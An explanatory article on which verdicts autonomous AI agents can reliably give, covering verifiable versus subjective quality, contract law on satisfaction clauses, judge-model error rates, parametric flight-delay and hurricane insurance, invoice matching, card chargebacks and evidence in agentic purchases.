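# Which Tasks Autonomous AI Agents Can Be Trusted to Judge: Verifiable Outcomes and Subjective Service Quality

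## What makes an exchange satisfactory, and who can check it

An autonomous AI agent is a computer program, usually built on a language model (a system trained to read and write text), that carries out a task over many steps without a person directing each one. It can buy goods, sell them, or commission work from people and other agents. At the end of each exchange, a person or program has to decide whether it was satisfactory, and a payment or refund usually follows from this verdict. How far an agent can give the verdict alone depends a good deal on what the buyer wanted, because a buyer can measure only some of the things that matter.

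A customer might order 200 printed A5 brochures on 170-gram paper, due by Friday. The quantity, size, paper weight and delivery time are verifiable outcomes, meaning results that a third party can check against a stated criterion. Anyone can count the brochures, measure one, weigh a sheet, and read the delivery time in the courier's record. But two people could disagree about whether the design is good, or whether the brochures were worth the price, without either being mistaken. An exchange's subjective quality is the part of its worth that depends on a person's preference or judgement.

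Buyers often try to deal with this difficulty by using a proxy, a measurable substitute for what they care about. A shop that wants its brochure to bring in customers might count telephone enquiries over the following month. The count is exact, but enquiries also rise before a holiday, and a dull brochure with a large discount on the cover may well draw more of them than an attractive one.

### What the parties can see and what they can prove

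Economists distinguish between observable facts, which both parties to a deal know, and verifiable facts, which the parties can also prove to an outsider. The distinction belongs to the theory of incomplete contracts, which Sanford Grossman, Oliver Hart and John Moore developed from the 1980s on. In *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership*, Grossman and Hart (1986) modelled two firms whose managers each see how much effort the other has put in but cannot write a contract that rewards it, because no court could confirm it. To keep the model simple, they also left every later production decision out of the contract. They conceded that this was a very strong assumption, since real firms may struggle to specify quality in advance but "can surely at least contract on the quantity of input". Similarly, a printer and a customer may both see that the colours came out muddy, but the customer may have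 no way to prove to an outsider that this broke the agreement.

Hart's Nobel lecture, published as *Incomplete Contracts and Control* (2017), gives the example of a power plant that locates next to a coal mine. The plant needs pure coal, but coal has many possible impurities, and nobody can list in advance the ones that will matter. Ten years later, ash turns out to be the problem. If the contract doesn't mention ash, the mine may be within its rights to supply high-ash coal, which is cheaper to dig. Ash content is easy to measure, so the problem is a missing criterion rather than a lack of proof. Better drafting would have prevented it, but no drafting would supply a verifiable criterion for a brochure that "feels like us".

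In Grossman and Hart's theory, the owner of an asset decides whatever the contract leaves out, so a mine's owner chooses which coal to dig. They call this power residual rights of control. It can distort investment even when the parties get on well. In the model, the two managers renegotiate once they know what matters and split the gain equally, so each decides how much to invest beforehand based partly on what would happen if the talks failed. If B′ is the extra benefit, net of cost, that a manager gets from investing slightly more, the efficient stopping point is where B′(deal) = 0. The manager instead stops where ½B′(deal) + ½B′(no deal) = 0, which means investing too little if the investment pays off less without the deal. A printer in this position would put less work into learning one customer's house style than both of them would like.

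Clever drafting can sometimes make an observable fact provable. Hart describes a scheme that Eric Maskin and Jean Tirole published in 1999. Suppose coal costs the mine $40 a ton, but the mine's manager declares $60 in order to collect more. The power plant, which knows the real cost, challenges the figure and names $40. The manager then pays a large fine to a third party and must choose whether to sell at the midpoint, $50. A manager whose costs really were $60 would refuse, because the mine would lose $10 on each ton. A manager whose costs are $40 accepts, which shows that the declaration was false, and the third party passes the fine on to the plant. If the manager refuses, the plant pays its own fine for a false challenge. A manager who foresees this declares $40 at the start, so no court has to inspect the mine's books.

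Hart knows of no real contract that works this way, and he takes the absence as a sign that people who write contracts are not fully rational. The scheme also needs a fact that both sides know, but only the customer knows for certain what they think of a design.

### When the buyer can tell

Qualities also differ in when a buyer can check them. In 1970 the economist Phillip Nelson separated search qualities, which a buyer can determine by inspection before the purchase, from experience qualities, which the buyer can determine only afterwards. The shade and weight of the paper are search qualities if the printer sends a sample. Whether the brochures crack along the fold after a month on a shop counter is an experience quality. In 1973 Michael Darby and Edi Karni added credence qualities, which a buyer can't evaluate even in normal use. Whether the paper came from a sustainably managed forest,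 as the printer claims, is a credence quality, because the brochure works equally well either way.

An agent that gives its verdict on delivery can judge the search qualities. Delivery is too early to judge the experience qualities, so the contract needs a later verdict date or a right of return. The buyer's satisfaction is no evidence of credence qualities, because a delighted customer may have paid extra for a forest certificate that the printer never held. An auditor who visits the paper mill could settle the question, so a credence quality can be objective even when the buyer can't check it.

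### Satisfaction in US contract law

Courts have faced this problem in contracts that oblige a buyer to pay only if "satisfied". Spence (1958), in *Mattei v. Hopper*, set out two categories for the Supreme Court of California. If the clause concerns commercial value or quality, operative fitness or mechanical utility, the court asks whether a reasonable person would be satisfied. (Researchers who test AI agents on freelance jobs use a similar standard, the "reasonable client".) If the clause concerns fancy, taste or judgement, the buyer may refuse in good faith, which requires genuine dissatisfaction with the performance and not just regret about the bargain.

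Peter Mattei, a developer, had agreed to pay $57,500 for a plot beside his planned shopping centre, on condition that his agents first obtained "leases satisfactory to the purchaser". The seller backed out and argued that no binding contract existed because the condition left Mattei free to walk away at will. The court held that the contract was binding because Mattei had a real obligation to judge the leases in good faith. Spence put the leases in the second category, with taste, although their rents, durations and renewal options are all written down. The court would also have had to weigh the tenants' finances and the character of their businesses, and Spence thought such factors too many and too varied for a reasonable-person test. A purchase can apparently fall outside the objective category just because someone must weigh many factors against each other.

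*Morin* shows how hard the line can be to draw. General Motors hired Baystone Construction to extend a Chevrolet plant in Muncie, Indiana, and Baystone hired Morin Building Products to put up the aluminium walls. General Motors' representative rejected the siding because it looked uneven in bright sunlight from a sharp angle, and Baystone withheld the remaining $23,000 from Morin. The contract made the owner's decision on "artistic effect" final, which looks like a clause about taste, but Posner (1983), writing for a federal appeals court in *Morin Building Products Company, Inc. v. Baystone Construction, Inc*, upheld the judgment for Morin under the reasonable-person test.

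Posner relied on section 228 of the *Restatement (Second) of Contracts*, an influential summary of American contract law. Under section 228, courts should prefer to read the clause as requiring the satisfaction of a reasonable person, where it is practicable to determine whether such a person would be satisfied. Posner imagined two extremes. In one, the manager of a steel plant rejects pig iron because the pigs are not a pretty shape, which no court would allow. In the other, a buyer commissions a portrait that will please him "rather than a jury, even a jury of ...". A factory wall is closer to the pig iron. General Motors had specified unpainted mill-finish aluminium, which usually varies from sheet to sheet, and could have ordered painted siding if a uniform look was important. Posner admitted that this was conjecture, and that if the parties had really meant General Motors' private taste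 to govern, even an unreasonable rejection would have been proper. The reasonable-person test is therefore a default based on the court's guess at what the parties would have agreed, and they are free to agree on something else.

In *Gibson v. Cranage*, decided by the Michigan Supreme Court in 1878, a man had ordered an enlarged picture of his dead daughter on the understanding that he need not pay unless he liked it. He didn't like it, and the seller could not get a clear account of what was wrong. Marston held for the court that only the father had the right to decide. Marston wrote that other people might think the portrait excellent, while the person who ordered it was "unable to point out with clearness or certainty the defects". An agent that requires reasons before it accepts a customer's rejection would have decided this case wrongly.

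Parties can also let an outsider decide whether the work is satisfactory, and of these arrangements, this is the closest to an AI agent's position. Open Casebook's *Breach* reprints several illustrations to section 227 of the *Restatement* in which a building owner owes $20,000 for repairs once an architect certifies satisfaction. If the architect is honestly dissatisfied, the owner owes nothing, even if other experts think the work was fine. If the architect admits to being satisfied but withholds the certificate, the owner must pay. If the architect never properly inspected the work or made a gross mistake about the facts, the architect's honest opinion no longer decides the matter, and the owner must pay if the architect should reasonably have been satisfied.

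Two of those safeguards apply fairly easily to software. A reviewer can check a log to see which files or photographs an agent opened, and a gross factual mistake is the same whether a person or an agent makes it. Honesty is harder to apply because the illustrations were all written with a human professional in mind.

### Four characteristics of a task

Contract law sorts disputes after they have arisen. Whoever sets up an agent has to sort tasks beforehand, and Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, offer a vocabulary for doing so. The three Google DeepMind researchers list eleven characteristics of a task that a person or an agent might hand to someone else. Four of them bear directly on verdicts:

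- Verifiability is how difficult and costly it is to validate the outcome. Mathematical proofs and formal code verification rank high, open-ended research low.
- Subjectivity is the extent to which success is a matter of preference as opposed to objective fact. Their example of a highly subjective task is to design a compelling logo, which typically needs a person to specify what is wanted and several rounds of feedback.
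- Reversibility is the degree to which someone can undo the effects. Drafting an email is reversible and sending it is not.
- Criticality is how important the task is and how severe the consequences are if it goes badly.

Verifiability here is a matter of degree and cost, whereas Grossman and Hart use the word for the yes-or-no question of whether a court could confirm something. The looser sense is more useful for agents because most checks are possible if someone pays enough for them.

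The four characteristics vary independently. Whether the brochure paper is entirely recycled fibre is a question of fact, but answering it takes a laboratory. Whether a researcher found every relevant court decision is also a question of fact, and the only sure check may be to repeat the search. A customer's choice between two cover designs is subjective, yet it takes only a few seconds if the customer is there to ask. An agent that mails the finished brochure to 5,000 people can confirm from the records that it did so, but it can't take the copies back. Counting 200 brochures is as hard as counting 200 vials of vaccine, but a miscount of vaccine could hurt someone.

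A task can be objective and still be unsafe to automate. Some designers propose splitting a task until a machine can check every part, which makes it verifiable but doesn't change how critical it is or whether its effects can be reversed.

### Judge models

A judge model is a language model, or an agent built on one, that assesses someone else's work or conduct. Its operator supplies the task, the criteria and the evidence. The model returns an accept-or-reject answer, a score, or a choice between two candidates, often with written reasons. *Work Agents* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents that do digital work, treats any such assessment as a function of five inputs: the task, the state of the files and records at the start, the sequence of actions, the state at the end, and the outcome. Evidence outside those inputs can't affect the result. For example, a judge model that receives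 only the finished PDF of a brochure can't tell whether the printer delivered 200 copies or 20.

Either a program or a person can check whether an exchange was satisfactory, and the choice depends on the criterion. Xu and colleagues contrast SWE-bench, a set of software-repair tasks in which a program runs tests on the modified code, with PresentBench, in which a judge model goes through a checklist written for each task. A checklist helps because it replaces one vague question with several narrower ones, though some of these, such as "is the layout clear?", still require judgement. Like Posner's connoisseurs, a judge model that approves a design may be right about what most people would think but still misjudge what the buyer thinks.

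### Counting a judge's errors

A judge can err by accepting an unsatisfactory exchange (a false acceptance) or by rejecting a satisfactory one (a false rejection). The agreement rate is the share of cases in which two judges, human or machine, give the same verdict. Developers like to quote it because it is a single number, but it can be badly misleading.

Suppose a judge model and a careful human inspector assess the same 1,000 pieces of commissioned work. The inspector's verdicts count as correct, and only 50 pieces are good.

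| | Inspector: good | Inspector: bad | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge model accepts | 45 | 45 (false acceptances) | 90 |
| Judge model rejects | 5 (false rejections) | 905 | 910 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

The two agree on 45 + 905 = 950 cases, an agreement rate of 95%. But 45 of the 90 pieces of work that the judge model accepted were bad. If each acceptance releases a payment, half of the payments are for bad work. The 905 easy rejections account for nearly all of the agreement, and a judge that rejected everything would also have scored 95%.

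This judge model's acceptances are unreliable mainly because so little of the work it sees is good. It wrongly accepts 4.7% of bad work and wrongly rejects 10% of good work. If it judged 500 good pieces and 500 bad ones at those same rates, it would accept about 450 good and 24 bad, so only 5% of its acceptances would be false. A buyer could rely on its acceptances far more, even though its agreement with the inspector would fall slightly, to about 93%. Ordinary commerce often has the opposite mix, with 950 good deliveries and 50 bad. There, a program that accepts everything agrees with the inspector 95% of the time but catches none of the bad deliveries.

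The table also rests on the assumption that an inspector's verdict can be correct, which is reasonable for a count or a delivery time. For a design, the closest thing to a correct answer is the honest verdict of the person who ordered it, and a panel of other people is only a substitute. If two experienced art directors agree on 70% of brochures, a judge model that matches one of them 70% of the time does about as well as the other. A score of 95% should make a buyer ask how the developer chose the brochures.

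## Flight-delay insurance that pays by the clock

In September 2017 the French insurer AXA began selling Fizzy, a policy that automatically compensated travellers if their flight was more than two hours late. At launch it covered only direct flights between Charles de Gaulle airport in Paris and the United States, according to the announcement reprinted in Qorus' *AXA goes blockchain with fizzy* (2017). Travellers could buy it online until 15 days before departure and saw the compensation amount before they paid, according to Coverager's *AXA Launches Next-Gen Parametric Insurer Called Fizzy*. The Futures Centre, a site that follows new technologies, gave the example of a €5 policy that paid €100.

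Fizzy was far simpler than a judge model because it only compared a delay with a threshold, which required no one's opinion. Insurers call this parametric insurance. A parametric policy pays a sum fixed in advance when a predefined event occurs, whereas an ordinary policy pays for a loss that someone has assessed. The *Discussion Paper on Blockchain and Smart Contracts in Insurance* (2021) from EIOPA, the EU's insurance supervisor, lists rainfall, wind speed, earthquake magnitude and flight delay among the possible triggers.

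### From a late aircraft to a bank transfer

AXA stored each policy as a smart contract, a program that carries out the terms of an agreement automatically. The program ran on Ethereum, a blockchain, which is a record kept in identical copies on many computers so that its entries are hard to alter. A customer could therefore be fairly confident that AXA would not change the terms after the sale.

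A program on a blockchain also needs an oracle, a data source or procedure that tells it what happened in the outside world. Some oracles settle disputed questions by a vote, but Fizzy simply read global air-traffic databases. When the data showed a delay of more than two hours, the system searched its records for policies on that flight and paid the holders, in the order of steps that SiliconANGLE's *AXA utilizes Ethereum blockchain for new flight delay insurance product* (2017) described. If S is the scheduled arrival and A the actual one, the rule with the Futures Centre's figures is:

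payment = €100 if A − S > 120 minutes, and €0 otherwise.

An aircraft due at 8:00 that arrives at 10:25 is 145 minutes late, so each policyholder on board receives €100 by bank transfer without filling in a claim form.

EIOPA gives a sample of smart-contract code with almost the same rule, but it pays nothing for a delay of less than two hours and €100 otherwise. A customer whose flight was exactly 120 minutes late would receive €100 under that code and nothing under AXA's wording, "more than two hours". Coverager described the threshold as "at least two hours". The programmer has to choose one definition, although few customers would notice the difference.

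The method suits the question because flight databases already record arrival times, looking one up costs very little, and neither the insurer nor the passenger controls the result. AXA's competition entry, Qorus' *Blockchain based parametric flight delay insurance, with automatic compensation* (2018), also advertised a "no-exclusion principle", which presumably meant that the cause of a delay did not matter. This made the question easier, because if the policy had excluded strikes or bad weather, someone would have had to establish why each aircraft was late, which airlines and passengers often dispute.

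The blockchain contributed much less to the verdict. AXA said it had delegated the compensation decision to an independent network, but AXA still chose the threshold and the databases. In a comment on Finextra's *AXA launches blockchain to cover late flight compensation*, a reader, Ketharaman Swaminathan, asked what shortcoming of a central database had made the blockchain necessary. AXA would have paid the same people if it had used an ordinary database with the same feed and threshold.

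### Where the verdict could go wrong

If the feed lists an aircraft as 104 minutes late when it was 140 minutes late, the program wrongly pays no one on board. EIOPA warns that when an oracle supplies defective data to a blockchain "there may be no rewind or reset", so reversing a wrong payment takes a separate procedure. A claim form is a nuisance, but it gives the traveller a place to object. Without one, an unpaid passenger has to notice that the money is missing and find someone to tell.

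Data can also be correct but premature. AXA promised compensation "as soon as a delay of more than two hours is observed". According to an AXA statement quoted in Insurance Age's *Insurtech Futures*, the product tracked both departure and arrival, and paid if the flight arrived more than two hours late. Suppose an aircraft leaves New York 130 minutes late and makes up 15 minutes over the Atlantic. It reaches Paris 115 minutes late, so a program that acted on the departure record would pay by mistake.

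Blockchains add a delay of their own because the newest entries can vanish when the network reorganises its records. The longer a program waits to be certain of an entry, the older its data become. *The Benefits of Deploying Smart Contracts on Trusted Third Parties* (2020) gives the example of an insurer, Bob, who must wait for the blockchain to record Alice's payment before he can safely issue her certificate.

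Even with a perfect data feed, a policy must define arrival, because an aircraft touches down, reaches its stand and opens its doors at different times. The EU's Court of Justice had to choose a definition in *Germanwings v Henning* (2014), which concerned EU compensation for delays of three hours or more. The aircraft had touched down 2 hours 58 minutes late and reached its parking position 3 hours 3 minutes late. The court held that a flight arrives when at least one door opens, on the assumption that the passengers may then leave. A parametric policy can use any of these three events, but the feed must record the one it names.

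The rule fails in a different way for cancelled and diverted flights. A cancelled flight has no arrival time, so A − S has no value, and a careless programmer might treat the blank as "not late". A flight to Paris that lands in Brussels on schedule has an arrival time, but at the wrong airport. AXA's launch announcement gave a rule for delay and mentioned neither case. The designer can add clauses to cover both, but only if someone thinks of them beforehand, which was also the difficulty with Hart's high-ash coal.

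EIOPA concluded that smart contracts work only under narrow conditions, such as when a claim needs no physical inspection, there is no dispute to resolve, or a reliable oracle exists. An ordinary late arrival meets all three conditions, but a diversion may not.

### Why AXA withdrew it

AXA took Fizzy off the market at the end of 2019. A spokesperson told Artificial Lawyer that the product had missed its commercial targets because the market had too little appetite for it and AXA had not found the right distribution channels (*AXA Scraps Fizzy Insurance Smart Contract…But Still Interested in the Tech*, 2020). AXA had hoped to work with airlines, travel agencies and airports. Laurent Benichou, who led the project, wrote that the industry's appetite "was just not strong enough, whatever form fizzy was suggested" (quoted in Ledger Insights, *AXA withdraws blockchain flight delay compensation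 experiment*). Existing policies remained valid.

Benichou had told Sit (2017) at the start, in *French insurer adds fizz to flight delay cover*, that Fizzy was less valuable because an existing EU regulation, EC 261, already made airlines compensate passengers for long delays and cancellations. All of Fizzy's launch routes began or ended in Paris. Automatic payment also has a cost that AXA didn't dwell on in its advertising. Farrell (2019) told fellow actuaries in *Blockchain* that the insurer saves on administration but must pay every eligible customer, including the many who would never have claimed.

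None of AXA's stated reasons involved wrong verdicts, but Farrell described the project as small, so AXA would have had few chances to discover any.

### Correct verdicts and mismatched payments

Suppose a wedding guest lands in Paris 115 minutes late, misses the ceremony and receives nothing. On another flight, a passenger with no plans for the evening lands 125 minutes late, loses nothing and receives €100. Both verdicts are correct under the policy's terms. An inspector with the airport's records would agree with the program each time, and flight data accurate to the second would change neither result. But if the inspector judged by harm instead, the first verdict would be a false rejection and the second a false acceptance.

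Insurers use the term "basis risk" for this gap between the measured trigger and the customer's loss. It arises because delay is a proxy for loss. A two-hour delay may matter a great deal to someone with a connecting train and not at all to someone whose hotel is at the airport.

A lower threshold would help this guest but raise the premium. With a €5 premium and a €100 payment, the insurer breaks even, before expenses, if 5% of insured flights trigger a payment. Suppose 3% arrive more than 120 minutes late and 6% arrive more than 90 minutes late. Lowering the threshold from 120 to 90 minutes then raises the average payout per policy from €3 to €6, so the insurer has to charge more than €5. Most of the extra money would probably go to travellers who hadn't missed anything important, and a guest who missed a wedding because of an 85-minute delay would still get nothing. The insurer could instead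 ask travellers what they lost because of the delay, but then someone would have to check their answers, as with ordinary insurance.

### One bond and two hurricanes

Governments buy parametric cover for much larger sums. In 2024 Jamaica arranged $150 million of hurricane insurance through the World Bank, backed by a catastrophe bond. Investors in such a bond earn a return in quiet years and lose some or all of their money if a defined disaster occurs. Jamaica's bond divided the island and its surroundings into 19 boxes and would pay if a hurricane's track crossed a box while the storm's central pressure was low enough. Stronger hurricanes have lower central pressure.

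Hurricane Beryl passed just south of Jamaica in July 2024, but the country's catastrophe bond paid nothing. The trade news site Artemis reported a central pressure of 959 millibars as the storm brushed the coast, then 961 and 965 in later updates. In *Hurricane Beryl*, an analysis of Jamaica's disaster finance, Conor Meenan calculated that a track 15 km further north, or a pressure 10 millibars lower, would have released at least $45 million. Damage and losses came to about $200 million, or 1.1% of the country's annual output, and the authorities had declared the whole island a disaster area, as Fortune's *Hurricane Beryl didn’t trigger a catastrophe bond* (2024) reported.

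Critics blamed the bond's trigger. Bretton Woods Project's *Jamaica's World Bank brokered catastrophe bond fails to pay despite devastation* (2024) called the trigger's conditions extremely specific and noted that investors profit when such bonds don't pay. Meenan argues that Beryl was not a case of basis risk. The bond was meant for losses expected about once in 42 years, and Beryl was only the fifth most damaging storm in 25 years relative to the size of the economy. The finance ministry had said publicly that it did not expect every storm to trigger every instrument. Jamaica also had other money, including a $207 million credit line and $26.9 million from CCRIF, a regional insurance pool whose parametric policy paid out for Beryl.

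Five storms in 25 years is limited evidence, as Meenan acknowledges, but he makes a good case that the bond worked as Jamaica intended. He compares the payout with what the government needed and expected from this layer of its cover, while the critics compare it with the damage. Neither side disputes the pressure readings. The two parametric contracts also produced opposite results for the same storm, and both results could be correct because the contracts had different triggers.

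Hurricane Melissa struck Jamaica in October 2025, and this time the same bond paid in full. AIR Worldwide, the third-party calculation agent, didn't need to estimate the damage. It compared the storm's path and central pressure, as reported by the US National Hurricane Center, with the agreed triggers (World Bank, 2025). It confirmed the $150 million payout nine days after landfall, according to the World Bank's *Third Catastrophe Bond for Jamaica* (2026). Unlike Fizzy, the bond had an outside firm check the calculation before paying, which seems sensible when $150 million depends on the result.

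Jamaica bought $200 million of new cover in May 2026, for four hurricane seasons. The modelled chance of at least a partial payout is 3.86% a year, up from 2.34% under the 2024 bond, although some of the increase may come from a change of modelling firm. Investors receive a risk margin of 6.75% a year, or $13.5 million on the full amount, against a modelled average loss of about $5 million. Jamaica is paying well above the expected payout for money that should arrive quickly after a very bad storm.

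Other governments are also buying parametric disaster insurance. Mexico doubled its cover to about $575 million in June 2026 (Evans, 2026, *Mexico doubles parametric catastrophe insurance to ~$575m at 2026 renewal*). In July, a magnitude 7.3 earthquake off Mexico's southern coast appeared to fall just short of triggering the country's catastrophe bond (Evans, 2026, *Near-miss for Mexico's parametric catastrophe bond on Friday's M7.3 earthquake*). In October, a magnitude 7.7 earthquake triggered a $17.4 million payout to Panama under its CCRIF cover (Evans, 2026, *CCRIF to pay US $17.4m to Panama after M7.7 quake*).

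Mercer (2026), in *Parametric insurance*, reported a 2026 study of 362 small and medium-sized Italian firms that found smaller buyers also worry about serious losses that trigger no payment. More such buyers may soon enter the market, because Bermuda's regulator proposed a new class of insurer in January 2026 that could sell parametric cover directly to companies and governments. The actuary Xuan You, in *Beryl Missed, Melissa Paid*, expects many of them to be unfamiliar with basis risk. She wants actuaries to test the trigger against a range of plausible disasters and show each buyer, before the sale, where the payment would differ from the loss.

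## Matching an order against what arrived

A flight-delay policy depends only on the arrival time, whereas a company that pays a supplier usually compares three records, a procedure accountants call the three-way match. The purchase order lists what the buyer ordered and at what price. The goods receipt is the warehouse's record of what arrived, and the invoice is the supplier's request for payment. Software compares the three line by line, pays any line whose differences fall within a set tolerance, and holds the rest for a person to review.

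Suppose a factory orders bearings, seals and bolts, and allows a 2% tolerance on both price and quantity. The software measures a price difference as a share of the order price, and a quantity difference as the units invoiced but not received, as a share of the units ordered.

| | Ordered | Received | Invoiced | Difference | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bearings | 500 at $8.00 | 500 | 500 at $8.12 | price 1.5% high | pay |
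| Seals | 200 at $3.00 | 188 | 200 at $3.00 | quantity 6% high | hold |
| Bolts | 1,000 at $0.40 | 1,000 | 1,000 at $0.42 | price 5% high | hold |

The software pays $4,060 for the bearings. It holds payment for the seals because the supplier billed for 12 that never arrived, and for the bolts because their price is 5% too high. But the bolts cost only $20 more than agreed, while the software paid for the bearings even though they cost $60 more. The factory could add a rule that releases payment for any line with less than $25 in question. The software would then pay for the bolts but still hold payment for the seals, where $36 is in question.

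Companies accept small overcharges because a clerk's time can cost more than the difference. But a supplier who learns the tolerance can exploit it. Adding 1.9% to every price would bring in an extra $190,000 on $10 million of orders, and the software would approve each line. To catch this, the buyer has to add up the differences for each supplier over the year.

The match also depends on how the warehouse fills in the receipt. A clerk who counts the seals records 188, but one in a hurry may copy 200 from the supplier's packing slip. The software then compares the supplier's figures with each other and finds no difference. An agent that sees only the paperwork would also miss the discrepancy.

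### What the match leaves out

Even an honest count shows only that 500 bearings with the right part number arrived. They could all be cracked. A crack is an objective defect, so the factory can add an inspection report to the other records. But inspection costs money, and companies often test only a sample. If 10 of the 500 bearings are cracked, an inspector who tests 20 at random will miss all 10 about two times in three.

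Buyers of services can also set thresholds in a service-level agreement. *AgentSLA* (Jouneaux and Cabot, 2025) proposes a language for writing such agreements for AI agents. Each objective compares a metric with a value. In the paper's example, the average wait for the agent's first piece of text must be under one second over the last ten messages. The language also lets the parties record how uncertain a measurement is, which matters because the same agent can behave differently from one run to the next. Another type of metric tracks drift by subtracting one period's average from the next period's, so a customer can notice if an agent is slowly getting worse.

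A program can monitor all of this without human help. But Jouneaux and Cabot also list creativity and diversity as qualities of an agent's output, and they know of no precise metric for either. A customer who hires an agent to write advertising slogans can enforce a one-second time limit but not a requirement that the slogans be funny.

### Two kinds of card dispute

Card networks have separate rules for goods that never arrived and goods that disappointed the customer. In either case, the customer can ask their bank for a chargeback, which takes the payment back from the merchant. The August 2023 edition of Mastercard's *Chargeback Guide* requires only that a customer who received nothing describe the complaint and give a reasonably specific description of the purchase. The merchant's best answer is a delivery record. Visa's *Merchandise/Services Not Received, Condition 13.1* suggests certified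 mail or a carrier's certification that it delivered the goods to the correct address.

Mastercard's rules require more of a customer who claims that goods were defective or not as described. The customer must first have tried to settle the matter with the merchant, and the merchant must have refused a repair, replacement, credit or price adjustment. The customer must also have returned the goods or told the merchant that they are ready to collect. An expert's opinion on quality is optional. Visa (2024) advises merchants to answer each of the customer's points with documents such as the invoice or contract. For disputes about quality, such as a car repair or the state of a hotel room, the merchant may need a neutral third party's opinion.

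The two types don't separate the claims an agent can decide alone from those that need a person. Mastercard treats the wrong colour, size or quantity as "not as described", alongside poor workmanship. The 12 missing seals therefore belong in the category that sometimes needs an expert, although anyone can count them. Conversely, a customer who opens the parcel and finds a brick has a "not provided" claim. The carrier's scan is genuine in that case because a parcel did arrive, so a program that rejected every claim with a delivery scan would wrongly reject this one.

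An agent that reads the merchant's terms can also make mistakes. According to Visa, a shop's "no returns" policy has no bearing on a claim that the goods were defective or not as described. Under Mastercard's rules, however, the customer can't use this type of chargeback if the merchant properly disclosed the condition of the goods, for example by selling them "as is".

Visa has a separate category for counterfeits, and the customer's opinion isn't enough to qualify. The brand's owner, a customs or law enforcement agency, another government body or a neutral expert must have identified the goods as fake. This rule suits authenticity, a credence quality, since a buyer may wear a counterfeit watch for years without noticing.

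### Photographs of things that never happened

Customers and couriers often support their claims with photographs, which image generators have made much easier to fake. In October 2026 a café in Dubai said a customer had used an AI-generated photograph to claim a refund on a food delivery (Husain, 2026, *Dubai café says customer used AI to fake a food delivery disaster*). This is the café's account of a single order, so it doesn't show how common the practice is.

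Complaints about food are hard to check because customers don't return the food. A furniture shop can inspect a broken chair once the customer sends it back, but a restaurant has only a photo of the spilled curry, taken by the person who wants the refund. A courier could also fake a delivery by generating a picture of a bag on the customer's doorstep.

Even a judge model that made no mistakes in reading images could accept a fake photograph of a spill, because the fake may look exactly like a real one. The image alone may not be enough to tell whether it shows this order. A delivery company could require couriers to take the photograph inside its own app, which would also record the phone's location. This makes cheating harder, although a determined courier could stand at the door and photograph a screen.

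### Misreading a genuine photograph

Judge models also make mistakes with real pictures. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy. One question is how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a group have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 families of four, an original and three close variants, and every model answered every question six times.

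The best five models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. Kelly and colleagues also use a stricter measure, the chance that a model answers all four questions in a family correctly four times each, which takes 16 correct answers in a row. If a model answered a question correctly *c* times out of six, the chance that four answers drawn from those six are all correct is C(*c*, 4) / C(6, 4), where C(*n*, 4) is the number of ways to choose four items from *n*. The score for a family is the product of these chances for its four questions. A model that makes one mistake in a family's 24 answers has a single-try accuracy of 96%, but its family score is 1 × 1 × 1 × 5/15, or 33%. On this measure the top five averaged 85.8%, and the best, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 92.4%.

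Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers across all 18 models. Misjudged positions, directions and paths made up 31%, and miscounted objects 23%. More than half of the counting errors were close, typically off by one, and partly hidden objects were a recurring cause. Such errors are a problem when counting seals in a photograph of a full crate, where an answer of 199 looks as plausible as 200. Longer reasoning helped much less with pictures than with text. When Kelly and colleagues cut the reasoning effort of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon from high to low, its family score fell by 42 percentage points on mathematical and algorithmic questions but only 3 on vision.

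Asking a model several times and taking the majority answer would help with questions it usually gets right, but about half of the shortfall in the family scores came from questions that a model got wrong on all six tries. Adding a second model may not help much either, because different models often got the same question wrong. In one spatial reasoning family, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant.

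These figures probably overstate how often a model would misread an ordinary delivery photograph, because the researchers kept only questions that at least one model had already failed. People also made mistakes. Individual volunteers answered 90.8% of the original questions correctly, even though the researchers had dropped any question that fewer than three of four people solved. But in the wider pool of candidate questions, people did best on the visual ones, where the models did worst, so a person may be a more useful second check on a photograph than another model. For a crate of identical seals, a scale would probably be a better check than either.

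### Proving what the agent agreed to

The three-way match depends on buyer and seller agreeing on what was ordered. When an agent buys from a website, this can be hard to establish afterwards. Visa expects an online merchant to have the customer acknowledge its refund policy, for instance with a "click to accept" button. An agent can click the button, but a record of the click doesn't show which terms were on the screen.

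de Valois-Franklin, Bogdan and colleagues (2026), in *Get In, Decide, Prove*, examined this problem from the merchant's side. They gave a shopping task to each of four large merchants' websites, with fixed dates or a service address, a firm budget and a refund condition, and asked whether the published terms settled each requirement. None of the four sites settled all of them. A resort listed a nightly rate with a mandatory charge included but gave no information about tax, so an agent couldn't tell whether the stay fitted the budget. A hotel disclosed a mandatory nightly fee for the site's default dates but not for the dates in the task. Anyone who checked the hotel's page later with different dates could have seen different terms from the agent.

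The researchers also graded the records that might help in a dispute:

| Record | What it can support |
|---|---|
| The agent's own log | The agent reports having seen these terms |
| An offer signed by the merchant | The merchant committed to these terms |
| A capture by an independent witness | The merchant displayed these terms at a stated time |
| A payment processor's record | The amount, merchant, time and payment status |
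| A carrier's scan | A delivery event and its time |

At all four merchants, the agent's log was the only record of the terms before purchase. A log is weak evidence when the agent's conduct is in dispute, like the café customer's photograph. A completed purchase might have added a confirmation or a processor's record, but the researchers stopped before checkout. An AI assistant that had helped write the criteria judged each site once, so the four cases illustrate the problem but don't show how common it is.

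A larger test applied fixed rules instead of having a model read the pages. Of 330 merchants with online stores, only 18 published enough information for the rules to determine the full cost of an order, including tax and shipping. 178 others failed, 137 of them because of tax, and the result was inconclusive for the remaining 134.

The figure of 18 is probably too pessimistic. The rules did not let the agent look up a local tax rate, although the budget allowed 25% above the displayed price, more than enough to cover sales tax in New York, where the order was going. An AI model audited a sample of the verdicts on terms and agreed with only 57% of the failures, mostly because the rules had missed terms stated on the page. De Valois-Franklin and colleagues work for a company with a commercial interest in assessing merchants.

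Signed records would settle some of these disputes. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, for example, has the merchant sign the checkout it offers, so it can't later deny the terms. The signature doesn't show that the agent ordered what its user wanted. PaymentsJournal's *Searching for Trust in Agentic Commerce* gives the example of an agent buying light blue shoes instead of dark blue, and notes that merchants often bear the cost today. If the agent ordered light blue, and the shop shipped and billed for light blue, all three records match and the software pays. To catch the mistake, someone has to keep the user's original instruction and compare the order with it too.

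## Software that passes its tests but is turned away by maintainers

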